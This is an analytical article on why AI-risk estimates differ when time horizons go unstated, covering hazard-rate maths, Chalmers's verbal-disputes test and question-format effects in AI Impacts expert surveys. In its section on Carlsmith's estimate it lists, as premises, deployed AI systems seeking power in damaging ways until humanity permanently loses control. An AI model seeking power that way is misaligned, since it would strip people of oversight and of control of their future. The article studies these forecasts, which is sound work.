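# Unstated time horizons in disagreements about AI risk

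## What is a time horizon, and how can leaving it out cause a disagreement?

The time horizon of a claim about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is the period the speaker means it to cover, such as the next ten years, this century, or all of the future. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same phrase for how long a task an AI can complete, which is a different quantity.) Researchers, executives and commentators have disagreed for years about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some also include a permanent loss of control over the future. Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and whatever comes after it. Many people sum up their view as their probability that AI causes an existential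 catastrophe, informally called P(doom), often without saying by when.

Suppose Anna says "AI is an existential risk" and Ben says "no, it isn't", but both, if pressed, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% over the next ten years and 20% over the next hundred. Anna is talking about the century because she has her grandchildren in mind, while Ben is thinking of the next few budgets and is talking about the decade. They don't disagree about any fact about AI, but they could still argue at length and each decide that the other is foolish.

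In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists several things people mean by P(doom), including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) arrives. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the indefinite future. These readings have different cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's view. One crux may be whether large language models can become AGI at all, and another may be whether a superintelligence would be hard to align, that is, to give the goals its makers intend. King describes the essay as speculation informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, so it is decent evidence that the ambiguity exists but weak evidence of how often it misleads people. A commenter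 on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay described someone the ambiguity would especially affect, a person who thinks that current language models will never reach AGI but that real AGI will be difficult to align. That person can hold a high P(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030, so they have no clear way to answer when someone asks for their P(doom) without giving a date.

### How a yearly risk adds up

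The cumulative probability of an event, P(T), is the chance that it has happened by time T. It cannot fall as T gets later, because any catastrophe that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has therefore made a mistake.

An estimate can also change because someone changes their mind, even when the time horizon stays the same. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. A year later, he raised his estimate for the same date to more than 10%.

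The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. To get from the hazard rate to the cumulative probability, cut the period into short steps of length Δt. The chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − h(t)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms. As the steps shrink, the product approaches exp(−∫h dt). The chance that the event does happen is whatever remains:

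P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

With a constant hazard rate of 0.5% a year the integral is just 0.005 × T. That gives about 5% over 10 years, 12% over 25 years and 39% over 100 years. So a person with a single, unchanging belief about AI can honestly report any of those figures, and a listener who hears "5%" from one person and "39%" from another has no way of telling whether they disagree. (The figure for the century is about eight times the figure for the decade, and not ten times, because the catastrophe can only happen once.)

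The calculation also works in reverse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies it to a different danger, engineered pandemics, and converts cumulative forecasts of human extinction into a constant yearly rate. That rate is about 0.023% for domain experts and 0.00016% for superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Both figures assume that the rate is zero until a "time of perils" begins and constant from then on. If the perils began later and the forecast stayed the same, the yearly rate would have to be higher, because the same total risk would be spread over fewer years.

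The hazard rate need not be constant, and for AI there are good reasons to doubt that it would be. One of the economic models in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the hazard rate proportional to the logarithm of consumption, on the assumption that more advanced AI increases both output and danger. If consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same amount every year. In another version, it levels off at a ceiling.

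How the rate changes over time matters a good deal for short horizons. If the rate starts at zero and climbs by 0.01 percentage points a year, the cumulative probability is about 0.5% over 10 years, 3% over 25 and 39% over 100. Someone who believes this would agree with a believer in the constant rate about the century, but their estimates for the first decade would differ tenfold. Anna and Ben's shared beliefs also require a climbing rate, because a constant rate that produced their 20% over a century would produce about 2.2% in the first ten years, more than double what they both expect.

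Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) departs further from the constant rate by using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes, come from being in a vulnerable condition and build up for as long as it lasts. Step risks come from a single transition. McAleese counts the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, with a cumulative probability that rises sharply around the date of arrival and then probably levels off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence can prevent any later one.

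This changes the answer to Fridman's version of the question, which has no end date. Under a constant hazard rate, however small, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens approaches 100%. Under a step risk, it levels off at the chance that the step happens and goes wrong, which could be 90% or 1%.

### Arrival, and what happens after it

If most of the danger comes with a transition, the natural way to break up the risk is into two parts:

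P(T) ≈ A(T) × c

Here A(T) is the probability that AI of some stated level has arrived by time T, and c is the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe given that such AI has arrived. Only A(T) depends on the horizon.

Carlsmith's estimate is a worked example. He gives 65% to the claim that by 2070 people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position. Five further premises follow, each conditional on the ones before:

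- people have strong incentives to build such systems (80%);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways (65%);
- this scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
- that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The five probabilities multiply to about 8%, and multiplying that by the 65% chance that the systems will be feasible by 2070 gives about 5%. A reader who is certain of feasibility by 2070 but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith should say 8%. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own numbers in this way. He also warns that his numbers are "for 2070 in particular", and that choosing a later date, or taking the arrival of sufficiently advanced systems as given, would raise them. He chose 2070 because he wanted readers to keep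 in mind that they or their children should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The main arguments, he notes, do not need any particular period.

The two-part formula is a simplification in at least two ways. It ignores the delay between arrival and harm, as if every catastrophe that AI was ever going to cause took place on the day it arrived. A fuller version is

P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ a(s) × c × F(T − s) ds

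where a(s) is the probability density of arrival at time s, and F(u) is the share of the eventual risk that has struck within u years of arrival. The simple formula sets F to 1 throughout.

McAleese cites a 2014 survey whose median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of following human-level machine intelligence within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. The survey is an old forecast, but its figures can illustrate how much the delay between the two could matter. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030, only superintelligence is dangerous, and creating it carries a 20% chance of immediate catastrophe. The risk is then 2% by 2032 and 15% by 2060. Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, therefore affects any risk estimate for a near date.

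The formula also treats the conditional risk as constant, but it may depend on when AI arrives. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence created that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. On those numbers, the risk is 40% if superintelligence arrives in 2032 and 10% if it arrives in 2062. He calls the estimates very uncertain, and the straight-line decline is clearly a simplification. But if the risk does fall roughly this way, two people who agree about the danger but expect AI at different times will give different conditional risks.

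### Two disagreements that sound the same

Suppose three people use the simple formula. Clara thinks that AGI will very likely arrive by 2040 and that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Dev agrees with her about the risk but expects AGI to arrive much later. Finn agrees with Clara about when AGI will arrive but thinks the risk is 0.2%, a hundred times lower than her estimate.

| | Conditional risk | Arrival by 2040 | Risk by 2040 | Arrival by 2100 | Risk by 2100 |
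|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20% | 80% | 16% | 98% | 19.6% |
| Dev | 20% | 10% | 2% | 90% | 18% |
| Finn | 0.2% | 80% | 0.16% | 98% | 0.196% |

In a conversation about the next fifteen years, Dev and Finn would both come across as sceptics. Move the conversation to 2100 and Dev is on Clara's side, with less than two percentage points between them. Finn has gone nowhere. No choice of date brings Finn any closer to Clara, because the date affects only the arrival term and they already agree on that. The ratio of any two people's estimates makes this plain:

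P₁(T) / P₂(T) = [A₁(T) / A₂(T)] × [c₁ / c₂]

If both people think that AGI will come eventually, the arrival ratio tends towards 1 as T moves later, leaving only the ratio of their conditional risks. If only one of them thinks so, because the other believes that AGI is impossible or that humanity will choose never to build it, their arrival estimates will still differ however late T is.

An argument without dates can hide four kinds of difference, and these examples show three of them. Anna and Ben differ in the period they are talking about, so their beliefs are compatible. Clara and Dev differ on arrival date, since they can speak about the same period and still expect advanced AI, or its effects, at different times. Clara and Finn differ on conditional risk. The fourth kind is a difference of priority, where two people agree on every probability but disagree about how much a later harm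 should count now, or when to start work on it.

### Which of these are only about words?

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to find out. On his account, a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. One of his examples is close to the case of Anna and Ben. One person says that Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another says that he is not, meaning tall for a basketball player. "Tall" needs a comparison class, which neither speaker has given, and "risk" needs a time period in much the same way.

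Chalmers's test, which he calls the method of elimination, is to bar the suspect word and then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree, where that disagreement is part of the original one. The dispute was at least partly about something real if there is such a sentence, and verbal if there isn't. To judge whether the leftover disagreement is part of the original, he suggests asking whether settling it either way would bring reasonable parties to agree on the original claim too.

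Suppose Anna and Ben stop using the phrase "existential risk" and instead give probabilities for specific periods. Both say 1% for ten years and 20% for a hundred. They have nothing left to dispute about the future of AI, so a disagreement that comes only from having different periods in mind is about words.

After restating their risk estimates for 2040, Clara and Dev still disagree about the sentence "AGI will exist by 2040". If they agreed on its probability, their estimates would converge, so their dispute is substantive. It might still rest on a difference in how they use the word "AGI", if Clara would apply it to a system that Dev would call a clever tool. For such cases, Chalmers advises repeating the test without the disputed word and asking instead about particular things that the AI could or could not do. Clara and Finn disagree about what happens after AGI arrives, and redefining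 the period would not resolve that.

Real arguments mix verbal and substantive disagreement. Suppose Clara says 19.6% with 2100 in mind, and Dev says 2% with 2040 in mind. Chalmers would class this disagreement as partly verbal, and how much of it remains depends on the date they agree to discuss. They nearly agree about 2100, but most of the gap remains if they discuss 2040. Stating their horizons lets them see what they disagree about, but they still have to decide which horizon is worth discussing.

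The reverse problem gets less attention. Chalmers points out that agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. If Clara speaks about 2040 and Dev about 2100, they report 16% and 18%. They would seem to agree, even though one thinks AGI by 2040 is eight times as likely as the other does.

Even when two people have the same period in mind, they can talk past each other because they mean different outcomes by "doom". In a comment under King's essay, an imaginary Alice gives a P(doom) of 90% and an imaginary Bob gives 5%. Both think it very likely that humanity will lose power to AI, and neither worries much that AI will kill everyone, but only Alice counts the loss of power as doom. In the LessWrong discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, one participant argues that a 20% P(doom) is compatible with a 90–98%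 chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which covers futures where humans survive comfortably in one solar system and AI takes the rest of the universe.

Chalmers notes some limits to his test. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so an argument over AI risk may be verbal between Anna and Ben but not between Clara and Finn. Some verbal disputes also matter, because the label itself has practical consequences. His examples are "torture" and "terrorism", and "existential risk" has become a similar label for anyone deciding what to fund or regulate. The test can also fail when a language has no other words for what is in dispute. Chalmers gives the example of a language with only one moral term, where barring that term may make a real moral disagreement impossible to state. Dates and probabilities don't have this problem.

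That caveat matters when people differ about priorities. Two people who agree on how likely a danger is by each date can still disagree about whether to start work on it now. Their disagreement is substantive, though no forecast will settle it, and it can be mistaken for a difference in time horizon. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual response to finding that a dispute is verbal, which is to declare it over. That is the right response to Anna and Ben's forecasts. Ben may have chosen ten years out of habit, but he may also think that a danger more than ten years away doesn't deserve anyone's attention yet. In that case, he and Anna do disagree, about priorities rather than probability.

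Someone can expect AGI to arrive late without sharing Ben's view. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about 10% this century. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he also argued for preparing now, with a moratorium on superintelligence.

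## Do experts give different dates when the question is turned round?

Turning a conditional risk into a risk by some date requires A(T), the probability that advanced AI has arrived by time T. Many published figures for A(T) come from surveys of AI researchers, which can use two kinds of question. In a fixed-year question, respondents give the probability that this kind of AI will exist in a stated number of years, such as 20. In a fixed-probability question, they give the number of years until that probability reaches a stated level, such as 50%.

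A coherent forecaster should give the same curve A(T), of probability against years, whether answering fixed-year questions, which ask for a probability, or fixed-probability questions, which ask for a year. Someone who would say "50%" when asked about 20 years from now should say "20 years" when asked for their 50% date. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two formats "logically equivalent", except that a few questions in each will pick out different points on the curve.

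The equivalence also holds for the medians of large groups, so a survey can test it without asking anyone both questions. People who think the chance reaches 50% within 20 years should also give a 50% date within 20 years. If they make up half of the group, the median answer should be 50% when the question fixes the date at 20 years, and 20 years when it fixes the chance at 50%. So if you split a large group at random and give each half a different format, the two sets of medians should lie on a single curve.

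The one exception is someone who sees a 30% chance that the AI will never exist. Their probability that it will exist by a given year levels off at 70% as the years get later. They can answer a question about any fixed year, but they would have to say "never" if asked when the chance reaches 90%.

### The 2023 survey

The largest test comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the October 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole survey.

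The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The two versions of the question were very similar, as the previous year's questionnaire shows (AI Impacts, 2022). Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they expected the probability of such machines existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability that the machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

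In 2023, the 50% point lay 17 years away for the researchers who supplied dates and 34 years away for those who supplied probabilities. That is 2040 against 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, which produced the survey's much-quoted combined date of 2047. The gap between the formats is wider than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift that the paper treats as one of its main findings. (The shift isn't an artefact of the format, because both surveys mixed the two in the same way.)

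To get these dates, the survey team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a gamma distribution has only two parameters and so generally can't pass through three points. Some of the fits were very poor. For example, one respondent gave 90% by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, though, the combined result barely changed.

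The raw medians, which need no curves at all, show the same thing:

| Milestone | Respondents who supplied dates | Respondents who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 50 | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| All occupations | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70, 90% at 100 | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

For all tasks, the second group's dates are twice as far away as the first group's at both probabilities where the two can be compared, 10% and 50%. For 20 years ahead, the first group's median probability is 50% and the second group's is 30%.

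The formats are harder to compare for all occupations, because the answers from the group that gave probabilities never reached 50%. The only level the two groups share is 10%, where they nearly agree: the group that gave dates put it at 40 years and the other group at 50. The difference seems to grow later. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates from the group that gave dates puts the probability at about 23% at 50 years, compared with the other group's 10%.

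Answers vary much more between people than between formats. Of the researchers asked how likely it was that machines could do all tasks in 40 years, the middle 70% gave answers from 10% to 95%. They all answered the same question, so the format can't explain why their answers differed so much.

### The same comparison in other surveys

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and found the effect first. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for several milestones, and for some of them the two formats happen to land on the same year. The two probabilities in each row below should therefore match:

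| Milestone (2016) | Years ahead | Median when supplying dates | Median when supplying probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| All occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| All tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The two sets of answers match in only one of the eight rows. In the other seven, the respondents who gave probabilities were more sceptical than those who gave dates. The gap is biggest for the respondents' own job. Those asked when there would be an even chance of automating AI researchers gave a median answer of 50 years, while those asked for the probability at 50 years gave a median of 10%.

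In a regression on the all-tasks answers, Grace and colleagues found that people who supplied dates put the 50% point about 30% sooner, after controlling for region, seniority, citations and gender. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Region mattered far more, as respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave dates nearly three times as far in the future as those who had studied in Asia.

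AI Impacts also saw the effect in trial runs with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. But the effect varies by task. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked ten of the survey's narrower tasks in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. When respondents gave probabilities rather than dates, their forecasts were later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two.

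For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI will exist that has experiences such as perceiving, or feeling pleasure and pain. Each respondent gave either probabilities for set years or years for set probabilities. The median researcher who gave probabilities said 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The median researcher who gave years said 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. Among the public, the median probabilities were 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the median years were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

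Researchers gave a 70% chance by the end of the century when asked for probabilities, and 90% when asked for dates. The difference is reversed for 2034, where a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about 18%, but researchers asked about that year directly said 25%. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates, they found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88). So in this study, asking for probabilities seems to have made the curve flatter without making the middle of it clearly later.

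### Why would the format matter?

None of these surveys set out to explain the effect, but their numbers count against some of the simpler explanations.

People's reluctance to write down a high probability doesn't fully explain the difference between the formats. A fixed-probability question avoids this reluctance, because the designers have already written "90%" and the respondent only has to add a date. If reluctance were the full explanation, the formats would produce different answers at high probabilities and matching answers at low ones. But at probabilities of 10% and below, the 2016 respondents were more than three times as sceptical about all occupations in one format as in the other. Researchers also readily give high probabilities when they believe them. In 2023, more than a quarter of those asked about automating retail salespeople within 50 years answered 100%.

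Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by whatever number you're shown. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may take them as a hint about when the event is likely to happen, and spread their probability over that range. This could make near events look later, as with retail salespeople. But it should also make distant events look earlier, by moving them into the next 50 years, and that didn't happen. For the job of AI researcher, the 2016 median probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 1% and 10%, which imply a much later date than people gave when they supplied the dates themselves.

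A different kind of anchoring fits better. Respondents asked for a date may work forwards from today and stop too soon, while those asked for a probability may work upwards from zero and also stop too soon. The dates would then be too early and the probabilities too low, which is the pattern in the AI Impacts surveys at both high and low probabilities. But this anchoring doesn't explain the answers about AI experience for 2034, where the people who gave probabilities were, if anything, less sceptical.

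When people name a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing some quantity, the range is usually too narrow. A respondent who gives a 10% date and a 90% date is naming such a range. If it is too narrow, their curve will be too steep, and the curve from fixed-year questions will look flatter by comparison. AI Impacts' short note *Chance date bias* does describe the fixed-year curves from 2016 as a little flatter.

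If the experts asked for dates had differed only in giving a narrower range, the two curves would cross somewhere near the middle, and those experts would give later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. That is roughly what happened with AI experience. But for all tasks in 2023, the experts asked for dates put a 10% chance at 5 years, while the others put it at 10 years. Something must have shifted the whole curve as well as changing its slope.

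The exception for people who answer "never" probably contributes too. Dreksler and colleagues asked separately for the chance that no AI will ever have subjective experience, and the median member of the public said 25%. At least half of the public therefore put the chance that some AI ever will at 75% or less. For those people no year has a 90% chance, so the public's median 90% date should have been "never", but it was 2075. The survey didn't let respondents choose "never" when it asked for dates, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the dates too early and less reliable.

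It is harder to say how much this matters for the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents could enter any number of years, and some entered very large ones. The mean answer for when there would be a 10% chance of automating all occupations was about 508,000 years, which is a good reason to use medians. At least in the all-tasks question, respondents also had to assume that science would continue, which removes one reason to think the machines might never exist.

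The best guess is that people asked to supply dates gave overly narrow ranges, which made their curves too steep, and that some kind of anchoring also moved those curves earlier. A cleaner test would be to offer different sets of years to different people. If the answer for 20 years ahead depended on whether the other options were 5 and 10 or 50 and 100, anchoring on the years would have to be part of the explanation.

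### Is either format more accurate?

Nobody knows which question format produces more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature in 2017. In the preprint of the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they still did not know whether one format was more accurate, so they averaged the two. That is reasonable, but neither group of respondents reported the average of 17 and 34 years as its belief.

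Some evidence favours asking for probabilities. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people express their uncertainty about a quantity either by comparing its possible values with a fixed probability or by judging the probability of fixed values. Judging the probability of fixed values did slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and whether the answers rose in the right order, and most participants preferred it. But comparing values against a probability wheel is quite different from typing in a date for the end of human labour, so this small advantage may not carry over to events that could be decades away.

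Evidence from the AI surveys leans slightly the other way. Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty song, using only answers from people who had supplied dates. He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened by early 2023, while the experts' forecasts implied about 9. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.19, where 0 is perfect and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The score worsened to 0.25 when he made every date 1.2 times as far off, but only to 0.21 when he made every date 1.2 times nearer.

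So the dates people gave were fairly accurate, and later ones would have been less so. The fixed-year format didn't necessarily do worse, though, because it produced later forecasts only half of the time in Levermore's own sample. He left the fixed-year answers out because the earliest year they covered was 2026. The 2016 respondents answered in May and June, so all of their ten-year probabilities could be checked by the end of June 2026. Scoring both formats on the same tasks would now give the most direct evidence available on which to trust. Even then, a format's accuracy on songs and card games over ten years may not be much evidence of its accuracy on all human work over forty.

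In some recent forecasts, experts have also expected AI progress to come later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert on its panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. If experts generally predict dates that are too late, the question format that produces earlier dates will look more accurate, but only because one error offsets another.

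### Changing the target matters more

The wording of the milestone makes a bigger difference than the format. In 2023, the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do all *tasks* by 2047. For all *occupations*, the date was 2116. Those dates are 24 and 93 years after 2023, nearly a fourfold difference, while the format made a twofold one.

The definitions are almost the same, since both concern feasibility and require unaided machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. If anything, the order of the dates is backwards. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, and the date for all tasks should be no earlier than the date for all occupations. In 2016, the median date for "all tasks" was even earlier than the one for the single occupation of AI researcher. Grace and colleagues assigned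 the questions at random, so the gap can't come from one group being better informed or more optimistic.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference. The questions differ in a few ways besides the key word. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. Before the occupations question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may well make full automation seem further off. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

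The last two would make this partly a verbal difference, in Chalmers's sense, because respondents would be attaching different events to nearly identical definitions. Thinking through examples would instead change which considerations come to mind, while the event stayed the same.

Adamczewski thinks the two questions are close enough to pool. With equal weight on each, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He argues that readers will otherwise pick the number they like, and there is some evidence that they do. Of 20 articles citing the survey, 7 reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. But respondents may have had two different events in mind, and pooling produces a single date for both. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined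 or unstable" rather than divided, because it depends so heavily on the wording.

All of these dates reflect what researchers believed in 2023. They are old by the standards of the field but are still cited. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists 2047 among its key findings on timelines, although it also warns about the effects of framing. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and Katja Grace wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they don't appear to have come out since. Newer surveys are poor replacements because they tend to use different milestones. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

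People arguing about risk usually quote a figure for A(T) without the question that produced it. With Clara's conditional risk of 20% and the 2023 medians for 20 years ahead, the risk of catastrophe by 2043 is 10% if machines that can do all tasks have a 50% chance of existing by then. It is 6% with the 30% that researchers gave when asked for a probability, and 0.4% with their 2% for all occupations. Two people who agree completely about how dangerous the machines would be could therefore differ by a factor of 25 on the risk because they quoted different survey figures, even though the researchers behind both figures came from the same pool and were randomly assigned their questions.

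## Do people give a higher risk when the period is longer?

People's estimates of the risk from AI should be at least as high for the next century as for the next decade, because the longer period includes the shorter one. If someone would give the same number for any period, that number is not much use as a forecast for a particular one.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a small test of whether people give a higher risk when the period is longer. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first word for word and added "within the next 100 years". That version was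 new in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which also lists the average answers.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Loss of control, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Adding the limit did not change the median, but it lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and the share of respondents answering at least 10% by six points. If the limit had affected nobody's answer, chance would produce a six-point gap between groups of this size only about one time in a hundred, so some respondents probably took the limit into account. But the drop is small given that the limit excludes everything after 2123.

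The loss-of-control question is a reason not to read too much into the drop. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high as the median for AI overall, and the mean was 3.2 points higher, a larger difference than the drop in the mean when a time limit was added. The medians came out in the same order in 2022, when about 150 people answered each question.

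Every respondent was also asked to assume that machines able to do every task will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of impact on humanity "in the long run". The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. The mean was lower than for the question limited to 100 years, even though this question had no end date and assumed the machines would arrive, both of which should raise the risk. Respondents may have given lower answers because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and some may not consider permanent disempowerment "extremely bad". Either way, the wording affected the answers at least as much as the time limit did.

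### Why was the gap so small?

Perhaps respondents assumed a period of about a century when the question didn't state one. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace says that the extinction question came at the end of the survey. By then, most respondents had spent a quarter of an hour thinking about AI in terms of decades, so they may not have considered the year 2500 without being asked to. If they did assume a century, their estimate for all of the future could be a good deal higher than 16%.

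Alternatively, they may have paid little attention to the period, as psychologists have found with more familiar dangers. In two of the three flood risk studies in Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher's *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006), people who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read about the risk for a single year. A 1% chance of a flood each year is a 26% chance over 30 years, so anyone who did the conversion would be equally worried by both. People seem instead to react to the size of the number and ignore the period. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein made a similar argument about seat belts in 1978, that the chance of injury on any one car trip is too small to worry most drivers, but the chance over a lifetime of driving is large enough to worry them.

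Those studies are about how people react to a probability they are given, whereas the AI researchers had to estimate their own. A closer comparison is work by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Daniel Kahneman, which Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015). Some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. At a constant hazard rate, 40% in three months would mean 64% in six. Superforecasters did much better. They gave 15% for three months and 24% for six, close to the 28% that a constant rate would imply.

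AI researchers are experts in AI and not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out, so the ordinary forecasters are probably the better guide to how the researchers would behave. But the researchers did distinguish between periods elsewhere in the same survey. Their median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of matching them and 60% within thirty years. However, each of those respondents saw both periods together, which is a strong hint that the answers should differ, while respondents to the extinction question saw one period or none.

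The respondents' answers may also be consistent with each other. If the danger comes with the arrival of advanced AI, a 100-year limit excludes only the cases where AI arrives, or does its damage, after that. The mean with the limit is 89% of the mean without it. A group would produce that ratio if its members shared one conditional risk and put 89% of their probability of arrival within the century. This fits the researchers' forecasts for machines that can do all tasks, which reach 50% by 2047, but not their forecasts for the automation of all occupations, which reach 50% only in 2116. Respondents thinking of the second milestone should have put about half of the risk within the century, which would have lowered the mean to about 8%.

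The survey can't separate these explanations, mainly because its time limit of a century is too long. Researchers who are worried about AI mostly expect the harm to come well before 2123, so the limit would barely change their answers even if they noticed it.

### A test that would tell

A better experiment would give separate random groups a short period, a long one, no period, and an explicit instruction to include all of the future. The explanations then predict different patterns:

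| Explanation | 10 years | 100 years | No period | "At any time, however far off" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents already assume a century | Far lower | About the same as with no period | About 16% | Higher |
| Respondents ignore the period | About the same | About the same | About 16% | About the same |
| Respondents expect most of the danger within a century | Far lower | Slightly lower | About 16% | About the same |

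The ten-year group matters most. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities put the median chance that machines could do all tasks within ten years at 10%. Others gave dates, and linear interpolation between those dates puts the chance at about 23%. If the risk depends on such machines arriving, and the risk given their arrival is about 16%, as the survey's means suggest, the ten-year answers should average around 2–4%. An average of 12% or more would be hard to explain without period neglect. This calculation is rough because it mixes medians with means, but the two predictions are far enough apart that a few hundred people in each group would be enough to distinguish between them.

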